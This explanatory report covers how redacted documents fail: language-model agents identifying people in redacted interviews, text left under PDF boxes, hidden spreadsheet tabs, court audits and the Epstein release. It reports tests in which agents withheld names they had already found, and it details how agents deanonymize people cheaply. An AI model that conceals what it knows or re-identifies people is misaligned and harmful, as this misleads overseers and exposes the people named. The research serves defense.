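In the Labour Force Survey test, the intruders knew that their targets were in the data, and spending about £13 per person on commercial records doubled their success. In the census test, 59 of the 81 claims were about the intruders' own family and friends. Someone who already knows the person has much of the outside information that a stranger would have to look for, so a neighbor or an ex-husband may be able to identify someone from a redacted text when a stranger could not.

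For medical text, Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk of re-identification is very low if the text is de-identified and stays in a secure research environment. They cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Only one targeted data that met a recognized de-identification standard, and it succeeded for about 13 records in 100,000. They also cite a US study covering 2019 to 2021, when more than 90 million health records were leaked or hacked, that found no case in which a patient had been re-identified or harmed.

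That record is somewhat reassuring, but a person who recognizes a patient in a leaked record has little reason to report it. Ford and colleagues also explain that nobody can calculate the risk for free text as they would for a table, because nobody knows which details a document contains until someone reads it.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the secure environment. Researchers must pass checks to enter and can't bring in other data to compare with the records. An AI agent with web search can compare a file with most public information about the people in it.

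### What language models have added

In 2024, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as a writer's location, occupation and income from clues in ordinary text. Lermen and colleagues note that models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and don't necessarily find more, but they work at a much lower cost. That lower cost weakens the argument that attacks are too much trouble to be common.

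In 2026, researchers tested agents that could also search the web. Several of the tests drew on a collection of 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which the AI company Anthropic had published in December 2025 after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) was the first of these studies. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later extended the work to the whole collection and introduced a larger test.

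| Study | Texts | Correctly identified | How the researchers chose the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews | 6 (25%) | Scientists who mentioned published work |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews | 9 (27%) | Scientists who discussed their past research |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226 (67%) | Users who had linked to their LinkedIn profile |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 interviews | 43 (3.4%) | Every interview in the collection |
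| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | 47% to 48% for the best five setups | People with a public Reddit post and a web page |

How the researchers chose the texts explains much of the variation. Li's six matches are 25% of the interviews she tried, but under 5% of the full set of 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues found nine matches, about 7% of the same set. For the Hacker News test, they chose people who had openly given their identity, then removed it with software. They say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most.

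For an ordinary person who talks about their work at some length, 3.4% is probably the most useful of these figures. It could be too low, because Wen and Li counted only matches they could verify and had no list of the participants' real names. The 3.4% figure is about 36 times the rate in the Google test, though an interview contains far more about a person than three searches do.

Li linked each interview to a specific publication, which identifies the speaker for certain only if the publication has a single author, as a thesis does. Each attempt at a match cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. She warns that more of the scientists may become identifiable as their unfinished work is published.

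When Li reported her results, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But participants in the general workforce group had been told in the interview script that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them, so some of them may have expected more protection.

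Wen and Li built the 822 synthetic interviews so they would know the right answers. Each draws on public information about a real person but leaves out direct identifiers. These people had an unusually large public presence, so the success rate of nearly half isn't a good estimate for a typical client or patient. The test is more useful for learning which defenses work.

Masking names and similar terms didn't help much. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of a sample of interviews. The sample included only interviews where agents had identified the person before the masking, and a success by any one agent counted. Both choices tend to raise the figure, but a strong defense should still have prevented most of those identifications. Replacing the revealing details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the agents' average accuracy, though several models dismissed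 the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

The agents' stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. In six of the setups, 18% to 45% of all the names they proposed were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they proposed with high confidence. In the Google test, the attackers' main problem was a long list of guesses that they couldn't confirm. An attacker using one of these agents could keep only the confident answers and be right about nine times out of ten, at least for people this visible online.

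Turning off web search reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, still identified 15% to 28% of the people using only knowledge from training. A private individual with little online presence would be much less likely to be identified this way than the people in the test.

Wen and Li also tried instructing the agents to protect privacy, which cut their accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6% on the interviews compared. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already come across it while searching. Someone who read only those answers would wrongly conclude that the agent didn't know who the person was. Wen and Li cite work by Ko and colleagues in which models worked out people's identities during ordinary analysis, without being asked to.

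## Covering text without deleting it

A redactor can black out the right words and still leave them in the file. Lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, did this in a document they filed in his criminal case. According to the legal blog ndtexblog, anyone could read the blacked-out passages in full by copying them into a new document.

### How a black box leaves the words in place

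A PDF made in a word processor holds a list of drawing commands, which a viewer carries out in order. One command might put the characters "Maria Delgado" at a certain spot, and a later one might draw a black rectangle over them. The page then shows a black box, but the name remains in the file's text layer, where anyone can search for it or copy it. A photograph of the page stores only a grid of colored dots, so turning some of them black erases what they showed.

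| What the paralegal does | What she sees | What stays in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a black box over the name | A black box | The name |
| Types Xs over the name in the original document, then makes a PDF | Xs | Only the Xs |
| Uses a redaction tool that deletes the characters | A black box | Usually the exact width of the gap |
| Turns the page into an image with the box in it, then runs text recognition | A black box | Roughly the width of the gap |

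Text recognition creates a new text layer from the image, so that layer contains only what is visible. The paralegal therefore has to black out the name before running it. Many scanned documents already have a text layer, and if she blacks out the name in the image without replacing that layer, the name stays in it. Text recognition also makes mistakes, especially on poor scans, so an agent could receive a garbled date or dose.

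Sometimes the software is at fault. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) tested 11 popular redaction tools they found through Google. Two of them, PDFzorro and PDFescape Online, left the full text under the box even when the user had chosen the redaction feature. A careful user would have had no reason to suspect this. Both developers have since fixed the problem.

### How often it happens in court filings

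*Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (Princeton CITP, 2011) describes Timothy Lee's search for this failure in 1.8 million documents from PACER, the US federal courts' online records system. His software looked for rectangles with the color, shape and drawing commands typical of redactions, and found them in about 2,000 documents. In a few hundred of those, a rectangle seemed to overlap text. Lee examined these by hand and confirmed 194 failures.

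About 130 of the failed redactions came from commercial lawsuits, where companies had tried to hide trade secrets such as sales figures. Others exposed medical information, addresses, dates of birth, or the names of witnesses and jurors, and one exposed the name of a minor.

The 194 failures amount to one in about 9,300 documents. But most court filings have nothing blacked out, so a measure of how well people redact should count only the documents that someone tried to redact. In Princeton CITP's *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?*, Lee identified 6,208 redacted documents in the same collection, which makes the failure rate 3.1%.

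But about two-thirds of the redactions in that count were Xs typed in place of the sensitive text, which deletes the text instead of covering it. For people who used boxes, a better estimate is 194 out of about 2,000, or roughly 10%.

This means that about one in ten of the boxed documents Lee found had readable text under at least one box. It is still a rough figure for several reasons:

- Lee's collection was not a random sample of court filings.
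- He could not count successful redactions that left no rectangle in the file, such as those made on paper before scanning. Including them would lower the rate.
- His software missed boxes drawn over scanned pages with no text layer, where a picture of the words may still be underneath. Including those would raise it.
- A filing with one bad box out of 30 counts the same as a filing in which every box failed.

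When Bland and colleagues tried Lee's detection method on court documents, almost none of the rectangles it flagged were redactions. If Lee's 2,000 documents included many such false alarms, the true failure rate would be well above 10%. But he had probably removed most of them, since he checked several thousand documents by hand, and a third of his 6,208 redacted documents is also about 2,000.

Bland and colleagues later searched about 10 million court documents and found 710 with readable text under boxes. That text came to about 140,000 words, including 6,541 names. The rate, about one document in 14,000, is somewhat lower than Lee's, but the two searches used different software and documents, so we can't conclude that lawyers had improved. The researchers found no such failures in about 1,500 redacted PDFs from three collections of government releases, and they attribute this to the agencies'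 more robust procedures. This failure seems largely preventable, unlike the missed names and disputed judgments of the previous two sections.

People also expose Social Security numbers less often by covering them without deleting them than by leaving them visible. Covered but undeleted numbers accounted for 71 of about 2,900 documents in a federal court study cited in a comment on Lee's post.

### Rows and tabs that nobody saw

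Spreadsheets have more places where data can be left behind. On August 3, 2023, someone filed a freedom-of-information request asking the Police Service of Northern Ireland how many officers and staff it had at each rank. *Penalty Notice Police Service of Northern Ireland* (2024), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes what happened to the request.

An employee opened a list of the whole workforce in Excel, made a summary table on a new sheet, and deleted all the other visible tabs. The original list was still in the file, on a tab that had scrolled out of view. The only sign of it was a row of three dots beside the remaining tab. The head of the employee's team checked the file, followed by the person handling the request and communications staff. None of them noticed the dots or knew what they meant.

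On August 8, the police service put the file on a public website, where it stayed for 2 hours and 20 minutes. The file contained the surnames, initials, ranks and work locations of all 9,483 officers and staff. Within a week, the police service was confident that dissident republicans had it.

In the MIT study, a second reader caught most of what the first had missed, but the later checkers here caught nothing because they were all looking at the same sheet. The ICO found that neither the staff guidance nor the checklists mentioned hidden data. The person handling the request first tried to copy the summary table into a Word letter, which would have left out the workforce list. When that didn't work, they attached the spreadsheet.

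The UK Ministry of Defence had made a similar mistake 18 months earlier. An official emailed a spreadsheet of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain after working with British forces. According to Vibe 107.6's *MoD breach was foreseeable failure that left Afghans in danger say MPs*, the file was thought to cover about 150 applicants. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) reports that it actually contained 33,345 lines of data on 18,700 applicants. The ministry found out in August 2023, when ten applicants' details appeared on Facebook. It later estimated that resettling people because of the leak would cost about £850 million.

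Accounts differ on where the extra data was. Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak* refers to hidden rows, while the BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* refers to a hidden tab. Either way, the sender saw a much shorter list. The BBC also reports that the ministry's guidance at the time explicitly mentioned removing hidden data. The ministry, unlike the police, had this guidance and still leaked the data, so a written warning is not enough to prevent the mistake.

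### Metadata and earlier versions

Files also carry metadata, which is information about the document, such as its title, its author and the software that made it. A client's name can easily end up there, or in the file name. Word documents can keep deleted passages as tracked changes until someone accepts the changes. A PDF can also hold old material, because some programs save edits by adding them to the end of the file and leaving the earlier version in place.

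In *A case study in PDF forensics*, Wyatt (2025) examined the Epstein files that the US Justice Department released as PDFs on December 19, 2025, and found that the department had redacted their text correctly. Standard tools initially showed no metadata in any of the 4,085 files. But when Wyatt looked inside some of them, he found a leftover record that named the programs the department had used. Ordinary PDF software doesn't display this record. Another file still had its title, author and subject fields.

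These leftovers revealed nothing about the people in the documents, but they show that a workflow can delete the text properly and still miss other parts of the file. They also show that one tool finding no metadata is weak evidence that the metadata is gone.

### Guessing a deleted word from the gap

When a tool deletes a name but keeps the layout, the width of the gap is a clue to the name. In Times New Roman, "m" is much wider than "l", so some names fit a given gap and others don't. Width can't always identify the name, since different words such as "martian", "templar" and "mineral" can have exactly the same width.

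Bland and colleagues found a stronger clue in PDFs saved from Microsoft Word. Word places letters slightly differently on the screen than the PDF's font would, and corrects for the accumulated difference as it moves along a line. The corrections are far too small to see, but they accumulate, so the positions of the letters after a deleted name can depend on which letters the name contained.

The attack starts with a list of possible names. A program works out where the surviving letters would be if each name had filled the gap, and discards the names that don't match the document. An ordinary laptop can test about 80,000 names a second. The researchers simulated this with names drawn from the voter rolls of three US states. The table gives the results for 10-point text, showing how often the most common matching name was the right one.

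| Font | Surname, from the width alone | Surname, from a Word 2007–2016 PDF | Full name, from a Word 2007–2016 PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman | 28% | 59% | 20% |
| Arial | 28% | 58% | 24% |
| Calibri | 66% | 81% | 38% |

The attack was much harder on real documents. The researchers tried it on 711 deleted names in files released under the Freedom of Information Act. In more than half of the cases, no name on their list matched. In the rest, the median number of candidates was 494, and the researchers narrowed only three cases to a single name. They had also picked cases that suited the attack, where Word's spacing was intact and the deleted name was the first redaction on its line. Only 8.8% of the redactions across their collections matched Word's spacing.

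The attack usually narrows the list of possible names but seldom identifies one person. It is more dangerous when the list is already short, as it would be for a deleted witness name in a lawsuit against a company with 40 employees. It doesn't work on account numbers in most fonts, because the digits all have the same width.

Turning the page into an image helps, but the width of the gap is still a clue to the name. In a test with ten name positions, the number of distinguishable widths fell from 2,017 to about 252 at ordinary scanning resolution, so each gap fit roughly eight times as many names. Typing Xs over the name before making the PDF leaves no gap to measure, and Bland and colleagues think this is probably the only perfectly secure method.

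### Why covered text matters more when software reads the file

A person who opens a badly redacted PDF sees a black box, and most people will never try to copy the text under it. Software that extracts text reads the characters from the text layer and may ignore the rectangles. If it does, a covered name appears in its sentence like any other word, and nothing in the text would indicate to a language model summarizing the document that the name should be left out.

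Artifex's *Unmasking Fake Redactions With PyMuPDF* shows how to find text under black rectangles using PyMuPDF, the company's programming library for reading PDFs. A program that uses the library only to collect a page's text, without checking for rectangles, could pass the covered words to a model along with everything else.

Whether this happens in a particular AI tool depends on whether the tool extracts the text layer, shows the model an image of each page, or does both. A model that receives only the image gets the same black box a person sees. But an agent that can run programs might extract the text itself, for example because a table was hard to read in the image. Lee and Bland's group counted bad redactions in files but didn't test what AI tools took from them, so their figures don't show how often a covered name reaches a model.

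The paralegal can check whether her tool reads covered text by making a one-page PDF with an invented name, drawing a black box over the name, uploading the file and asking for every name in the document. If the answer includes the invented name, the tool reads covered text. If it doesn't, the tool may still read covered text, because a model may leave out a name it has received. Agents in Wen and Li's tests sometimes withheld names they had already found.

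Even if a tool shows the model only images, a paralegal who uploads the PDF still sends the provider the entire file, including the text layer. Someone who gains access to the provider's servers could copy the name out as easily as from a court filing.

Spreadsheets carry the same risk. Hiding a row only changes a display setting, so a program can still read it. A program can also open a tab that has scrolled out of view as easily as any other. An agent asked to analyze the police employee's file could have read the tab that the employee saw only as three dots.

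### Checks that catch it

The easiest check is to select everything in the finished PDF, copy it and paste it into a blank document. If any of the covered words appear, the redaction failed. Lee recommends this but warns that it won't catch every failure. A scanned page, for example, may have a picture of a name under the box but no characters to copy. A more thorough check is to remove the rectangles and look at what is underneath, and Lee released a small program that does this.

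The paralegal can then search the pasted text for details she knows should be gone, such as the client's surname, the street and the last digits of the phone number. Unlike a human reader, a search is as thorough on page 31 as on page 1. But it only finds what she types, so a search for "Delgado" will miss the misspelling "Delgdo", and she won't search for a neighbor whose name she never noticed. Searching is therefore mainly useful for checking that she deleted what she meant to delete, since it is a poor test of whether she found everything.

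Automatic detectors can check large numbers of PDFs. The best known is probably x-ray, a free program from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that collects court records. It looks for rectangles and then for letters under them, according to the Free Law Project's *A library and microservice to find bad redactions in PDFs*. It reports the page, the position and the exposed text. The group reports in its *X-Ray Bad Redaction Detector* that it has run the program on millions of PDFs, but so far x-ray handles only rectangles on top of text. A clean result therefore doesn't rule out sensitive information in metadata or scanned images.

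A rectangle that overlaps text may just be shading behind it, so Bland and colleagues' detector also checks whether all the pixels where a letter should be are the same color, which would mean that the letter is invisible. When they reviewed its results on court documents by hand, 4% were false alarms. In another 7%, the box covered something harmless, such as the word "REDACTED".

None of these PDF checks would have found the police workforce list. For a spreadsheet, the clerk should unhide every row, column and sheet and scroll through all the tabs, or copy the cells she wants to share into a new file as plain values. Copying also works for a PDF when the agent needs only the words. The paralegal can paste the text into a new file, check it, and give the agent that instead of the PDF.

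## What audits and breach reports find in released documents

Covering text without deleting it is only one way to expose an identifier, so measuring how often identifiers are exposed overall requires searching documents after their release. US federal court filings suit this because most are public and a program can search millions of them for anything that looks like a Social Security number. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, has done this three times, most recently in *Unredacted Personally Identifiable Information in Federal Court PACER Documents* (2026).

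### Federal filings from 2022

The researchers picked 37 days in 2022 at random and used a program to search the nearly 4.7 million documents filed on those days. Two researchers then checked every hit. They found 22,391 unredacted Social Security or taxpayer numbers in 4,525 documents, or 0.10% of those searched. The numbers belonged to about 8,300 people, so each person's number appeared 2.7 times on average.

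About 72% appeared to break the privacy rules. The rest seemed to fall under the rules' many exceptions. For example, official records from a state court are exempt, and people who file their own number without redacting it give up the protection.

If the other days of 2022 were similar, between 30,000 and 45,000 documents filed that year contained an exposed number. The lower figure applies if the researchers drew only from working days, and the higher if they drew from the whole calendar. Senator Ron Wyden (2022) had complained to the Chief Justice that tens of thousands of Americans were exposed each year and that the courts weren't enforcing their own rules. Finding 8,300 people in 37 days is consistent with his estimate, even after allowing for exempt filings and for people who appear on more than one day.

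Other identifiers were missed more often. The Federal Judicial Center found unredacted birthdates in 0.86% of district court documents and home addresses in 2.7% of district court criminal documents. This may be partly because filers take less care with birthdates and addresses, which look less dangerous than Social Security numbers. Documents may also contain more birthdates and addresses to remove.

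The researchers also looked for minors' names, which are much harder for a program to find because a child's name looks like anyone else's. Someone has to learn the person's age from the rest of the document or another document in the case.

### Why 0.10% is not the failure rate

As in Timothy Lee's search of court records, most of the documents had nothing to redact, so the 0.10% figure doesn't mean that filers redact correctly 99.9% of the time.

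To get a failure rate, we would have to divide the documents with an exposed number by the documents that had a number to remove in the first place. Nobody knows the second figure, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Filings that had a number to remove | Failure rate implied by 0.10% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 50 | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 20% |

The average doctor in the MIT study missed 19% of identifiers. If filers failed as often and only one filing in 190 had a number to remove, the court rate would still be 0.10%. The court figure is therefore not evidence that lawyers redact better than those doctors.

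Lee's search allows a crude estimate of the failure rate, since about 0.34% of his documents were redacted. If that share still held in 2022 and every redaction hid a Social Security number, there would be 34 successfully redacted documents for every 10 with an exposed number, a failure rate of about 22%.

Neither assumption is safe. Many of the redactions Lee found hid trade secrets or other information, so the true failure rate could be higher. But a lawyer who types only the last four digits of a number has complied without leaving a visible redaction. There are probably a great many such filings, and counting them would lower the rate, perhaps to a few percent. The audit is good evidence of how much personal information is publicly available, but we can't use it to determine how often people fail when they try to remove that information.

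### A few documents hold almost half the numbers

Seventeen of the 4,525 documents contained 45% of the exposed numbers, an average of nearly 600 each. The other 4,508 averaged fewer than three.

The total of 22,391 is therefore much less stable than the count of documents. If the random sample had missed the days when those 17 documents arrived, the researchers would have found about 12,300 numbers, but the share of documents affected would still have been 0.10%. The document count is a better measure for comparing two years, because one long list of employees could make a year look twice as bad.

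A single case also distorts the count of failed attempts, in which filers knew they had to redact a number but did it badly. Filers had tried to hide 7,669 of the exposed numbers, or 34%, but 6,198 of those came from that one case. Without it, filers had tried to hide 1,471 of the remaining 16,193 numbers, or about 9%.

For a typical filing, 9% is the better guide. In the other 91%, the number was left in plain view. Some of those numbers were exempt, but many must have been left because nobody noticed them or nobody knew the rule. Better redaction software would do little about these, since the filers never used it.

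Even a single redaction failure matters to the people it exposes. A paralegal who overlooks an identifying number on one page usually exposes one person, but if her method of deleting text doesn't work, it will fail on every page where she uses it, and a long file can expose thousands of numbers at once.

### How the numbers get into a filing

The agency's first study, *Social Security Numbers in Federal Court Documents* (Cort and Cecil, 2010), has the most detail on where exposed numbers come from. Cort and Cecil searched 9.8 million documents filed in November and December 2009, checked more than 3,200 possible hits by eye, and confirmed that 2,899 documents contained at least one full Social Security number.

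Forms caused many of the failures. About 450 of the documents were a bankruptcy form on the debtor's finances. The current version asked for only the last four digits of the number, but some people wrote all nine, and others used an old version that asked for the whole number.

Another 284 were copies of a form that requires the debtor's full number and should never enter the public record. It often got there because someone had combined it with many other documents into one bankruptcy filing. A paralegal who merges a client's papers into a single PDF for an agent could easily make the same mistake.

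In civil and criminal cases, the numbers tended to be in exhibits, depositions and written answers to the other side's questions. Bankruptcy filings often included pay stubs. Lawyers mostly attach these papers rather than write them, and may read them less closely than their own arguments. Courts also made mistakes, often leaving numbers in criminal judgments and sentencing orders.

About a fifth of the documents exposed more than one person. Usually the second person was a spouse who had filed for bankruptcy jointly, but some of the people exposed had no part in the case. One debtor's tax return still showed the tax preparer's number. A bankruptcy filing listed the numbers of 122 creditors, and a product liability filing listed those of more than 300 claimants. Someone thinking mainly about protecting her own client could miss all of these people.

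Cort and Cecil also noticed many documents with student or account numbers that seemed to be based on Social Security numbers, a problem their count leaves out. These numbers often ended in the same four digits as a redacted Social Security number elsewhere in the document. A reader who noticed the match could probably work out the other five digits, even though the filer had followed the rule.

### Whether the courts have improved

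The three studies give these results:

| Documents filed | Documents searched | With an exposed number | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2009 | 9,830,721 | 2,899 | 0.03% |
| One month in late 2013 | 3,900,841 | 5,437 | 0.14% |
| 37 days in 2022 | nearly 4.7 million | 4,525 | 0.10% |

The nearly fivefold rise in measured redaction failures between 2009 and 2013 probably reflects a more thorough search. The Judicial Conference (2024), the federal courts' policy-making body, explains in a report to Congress that the 2009 search could read only documents that already contained machine-readable text. For the 2013 filings, the researchers first ran text recognition on the documents, so they could also find numbers in scanned pages. Given this change, they thought the courts had probably made progress.

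If the true rate was the same in both periods, the first search missed nearly four out of five affected documents. If the courts had improved by 2013, as the researchers believed, it missed an even larger share.

The fall from 0.14% to 0.10% looks more like a real improvement. The 2022 count included taxpayer numbers as well as Social Security numbers, which should, if anything, have raised it slightly. But a single month may not be typical of a year, and a different mix of filings or a less sensitive search could also produce a drop of that size. The mix of courts, at least, mattered little in 2009, when the rates were one document in 3,448 for bankruptcy courts and one in 3,194 for the others.

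Exemptions are also hard to compare. Cort and Cecil found no apparent exemption for 83% of the documents in 2009, while 72% appeared to break the rules in 2022. But Cort and Cecil saw each document without the rest of the case and usually couldn't tell who had filed it. Some of the 83% may have been filed by people disclosing their own numbers, which the rules permit.

### Reminders at the moment of filing

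According to the Judicial Conference, filers see a notice about redaction as soon as they log in to the electronic filing system. The notice includes a reminder that the rules cover attachments, and filers must check a box to confirm that they understand. Before they submit a document, they see the question "have you redacted?"

These reminders may well prevent some mistakes, but no study has compared filings made with and without them. A lawyer who has overlooked a number on page 31 of an exhibit will still honestly answer yes, and people who file every day presumably learn to click through the notice without reading it.

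The Conference's committee on court administration has urged the courts to build automated checks into their new filing system. Unlike a general reminder, a program could show the filer the unredacted number and the page it is on. It should work best for Social Security numbers, because they have a fixed format, and would help less with the minors' names that the Department of Justice is worried about.

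### Party names in benefit and immigration cases

Disability claims and immigration cases contain so many personal details that the privacy rules exempt them from redaction. The courts have tried to protect people in these cases by limiting access instead. The parties and their lawyers can read the whole file online, but anyone else has to go to the courthouse.

The judge's opinion is an exception, because anyone can read it online, and in a disability case it may discuss the person's illnesses at length. Since 2018, the Conference's committee has suggested that judges refer to people in these opinions by first name and last initial, so that Maria Delgado becomes Maria D. Many courts now do this, and some have made it a local rule, but it remains voluntary. In 2020, the courts changed their software to mask names in the copies of these opinions they send to GovInfo, the government's public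 document site.

This makes it harder to come across someone's medical history by searching for their name, but it does much less to stop a reader of the opinion from finding out who it is about. In the U.S. Courts' *Privacy Concern Regarding Social Security and Immigration Opinions*, the committee acknowledges that a determined reader could still identify the person from docket sheets, which list the filings in each case, and from other documents on PACER.

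The committee accepted that weakness to keep the opinions public. If the paralegal preparing a file for an agent shortens a claimant's name but leaves the case number, an agent with access to court records could look up the full name in one step.

### Releases outside the courts

Officials sometimes expose identifiers by deciding not to redact at all. In March 2025, the US National Archives released thousands of documents about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy, after President Trump said he didn't want anything redacted. The files contained the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, including former congressional staff members who were still alive. Many of the documents had been public for years with those numbers hidden.

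The earlier reviewers had therefore already found and removed the Social Security numbers. The mistake was to treat all redactions alike. Historians had good reason to want the names of intelligence sources and the locations of CIA stations, but a staff member's Social Security number has nothing to do with the assassination. Officials then had to offer help to the people affected, including credit monitoring.

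The harm a failed redaction can do depends partly on who receives the document. In 2016, the ICO fined a family doctors' practice in Hertfordshire £40,000 over a much smaller release of medical records. A father had asked for his son's records, and the practice sent them without removing the contact details of the boy's mother, from whom he was estranged. The records also contained details of her parents and of an older child who wasn't his. The mother had specifically warned the practice to protect her details.

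The dangerous details were those of the mother and her family. Removing the boy's name would have achieved nothing, because the father already knew whose records they were.

### What breach reports leave out

Regulators learn about redaction failures mostly when an organization reports itself or someone complains. The ICO and its Australian counterpart both record failure to redact as a separate cause of breaches. The US health department's public list of medical privacy breaches has only broad categories, such as hacking, theft, loss, and unauthorized access or disclosure. A hospital's failure to redact a record would normally be listed under the last of these, as would an employee looking up a neighbor's test results.

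The reporting rules also differ:

| Country | When an organization must tell the regulator |
|---|---|
| UK | Unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| Australia | When the breach is likely to cause serious harm |
| US (medical records) | For most breaches of unsecured patient information, but the public list covers only those affecting 500 or more people |

If the clinic clerk leaves Maria Delgado's name in one letter, the case will never appear on the public US list, however much it harms her. In Australia, the clinic might reasonably decide that serious harm is unlikely and not report it. The Australian scheme also excludes most state-run hospitals, which come under state law. Differences between the countries' totals would therefore reflect their reporting rules more than how carefully people redact.

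Comparing sectors within one country has a similar problem. Hospitals and local councils answer many requests for personal records, and most of those requests require them to remove other people's details. They could therefore report more redaction failures than retailers even if they redact more accurately. Breach statistics don't include the number of requests answered, so a hospital with ten reported failures could have answered 100 requests or 10,000.

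A rising count is also hard to interpret. Staff may be making more mistakes, handling more requests, or getting better at noticing and admitting errors. An organization that never checks the documents it has released may report no failures.

The largest gap in regulators' figures is failures that nobody has noticed. The UK Ministry of Defence took about 18 months to discover its Afghan leak, so the leak couldn't have been in any regulator's figures during that time.

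Redaction failures in files prepared for AI tasks are even less likely to appear in audits or breach reports. When a hospital sends a record to the wrong relative, the relative or the patient may complain. When a paralegal leaves a name in a file and asks an agent to write a chronology from it, she gets the chronology as usual and has no particular reason to look at the file again.

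## A large release under a deadline: the Epstein files

Unlike that paralegal, the US Justice Department heard about its mistakes within an hour of publishing millions of pages on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Victims, lawyers and reporters searched the files for errors. The department had also published the instructions its reviewers followed, so we know far more about this redaction job than about most failures in breach reports.

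### Seventy-two days

President Trump signed the Epstein Files Transparency Act on November 19, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), called it an unprecedented disclosure law. The act gave the attorney general 30 days to put nearly all of the Justice Department's unclassified records on Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell online in a searchable, downloadable form. The department could still withhold details that identified victims and a few other kinds of material, such as images of child sexual abuse.

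On December 19, the day of the deadline, the department published hundreds of thousands of pages and said more would follow. In a letter to Congress, the Department of Justice (2025) said that 187 attorneys had read the material before release and 25 others had checked their work. The department had asked victims' lawyers for names to protect, and had a list of more than 1,200 victims and relatives.

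By the end of December, the review had grown to 5.2 million files, according to Fortune (2025). In early January, the department told a court that about 400 attorneys would spend all or much of their workday on it, and Good Morning America reported that more than 100 FBI analysts would help. Many of the attorneys normally prosecuted crimes or worked on national security cases.

The department released more than 3 million pages on January 30, 2026, which brought the total to nearly 3.5 million. According to the letter it sent to Congress that day, the Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), more than 500 people took part, starting with over 6 million pages. They finished 72 days after the act was signed, six weeks late.

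Reviewers in the department's Criminal Division had to get through 1,000 pages a day, and more than two-thirds of the 232 people assigned there fell short, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026). Over an eight-hour day, that quota allows 29 seconds a page. The doctors in the MIT study would have read about 140 words in that time, or roughly a third of a full typed page. Many of the Epstein pages were short emails or photographs, which take less time. But the MIT readers only had to mark identifiers, and the fastest of them tended to miss the most.

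### What each reviewer had to do

The Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), dated January 4, gave reviewers several jobs to do on each document:

1. Tag it as responsive (covered by the Act), non-responsive, a duplicate, a technical error or in a foreign language. Only responsive documents went any further.
2. Add tags for certain subjects, such as flight logs, and list any government officials or politically exposed people it named.
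3. Redact it.
4. Select the legal reasons for the redactions.

The third job alone was much harder than following the federal court rules. Reviewers had to remove victims' names, birthdates, addresses, employers and medical details, their relatives' names, and anything else that would identify them. They had to consider, for example, where a victim had gone to school and whether she had appeared on a television show. They also had to hide the names of most government employees.

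The review software highlighted names from the victim list. The protocol warned that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and didn't work on images or Excel files. A reviewer with 29 seconds a page would be tempted to look mainly at the highlighted words.

Reviewers also had to judge each document on its own, even when it was an attachment to an email they had just read. This made it easy to divide the work among hundreds of people, but two people could redact two versions of the same email without comparing the results.

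A second group of 40 attorneys read a sample of the reviewed files and told the first group about common errors. If each had read 1,000 pages on each of the 19 weekdays from January 5 to January 29, they would have covered 760,000 pages, about a quarter of the January release. In the MIT study, a second reader cut the average miss rate from 19% to 6%, but a second reader who covered only a quarter of the pages would have cut it to about 16%. The feedback may have improved the first group's later work but would not have fixed pages they had already finished.

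Some files got extra checks. Federal prosecutors in New York searched for known victims' names in material covered by court orders there, and attorneys in southern Florida put their files through three rounds of review. In its letter, the department mentions no search for those names across the whole release.

In November 2026, a declaration filed in court identified the review software as Everlaw, a platform that lawyers use to sort and redact large collections of documents. Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but it is unclear whether the reviewers used them, according to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026). We therefore can't assume that the errors reflect human performance alone, or that AI caused them.

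### Where the redactions failed

Three news reports from the days after the January release describe most of the known failures. The Wall Street Journal searched the files for victims' names, in an analysis carried by To Vima. *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026), from the Associated Press, described a range of errors. Lee's CNN report, *Epstein victims’ lawyers ask judges to force takedown of released files*, quoted a letter from Brad Edwards and Brittany Henderson, two lawyers for the victims.

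The table sorts examples by the step that most likely failed.

| Step | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A 2008 email listed victims. Ten names were hidden, but one in the middle was visible. | To Vima |
| Finding | A transcript showed a jail worker's full Social Security number and date of birth. | Sisak and colleagues |
| Deciding | A name was hidden in one version of a file and visible in another. | Sisak and colleagues |
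| Deleting | Names and email addresses were still readable under thin lines. | Sisak and colleagues |
| Deleting | Double-clicking a redaction revealed the text under it. | Sisak and colleagues |
| Checking | Lawyers reported a minor's name 20 times in one document. The department fixed three. | Lee |

Some of this sorting is guesswork. Two reviewers may have disagreed about the name that was visible in only one version, or one of them may have missed it. Another email listed 32 underage victims, with only one name hidden. A tired reader might miss a name or two, but leaving 31 visible probably has another cause, such as a reviewer hiding the one highlighted name without checking for others.

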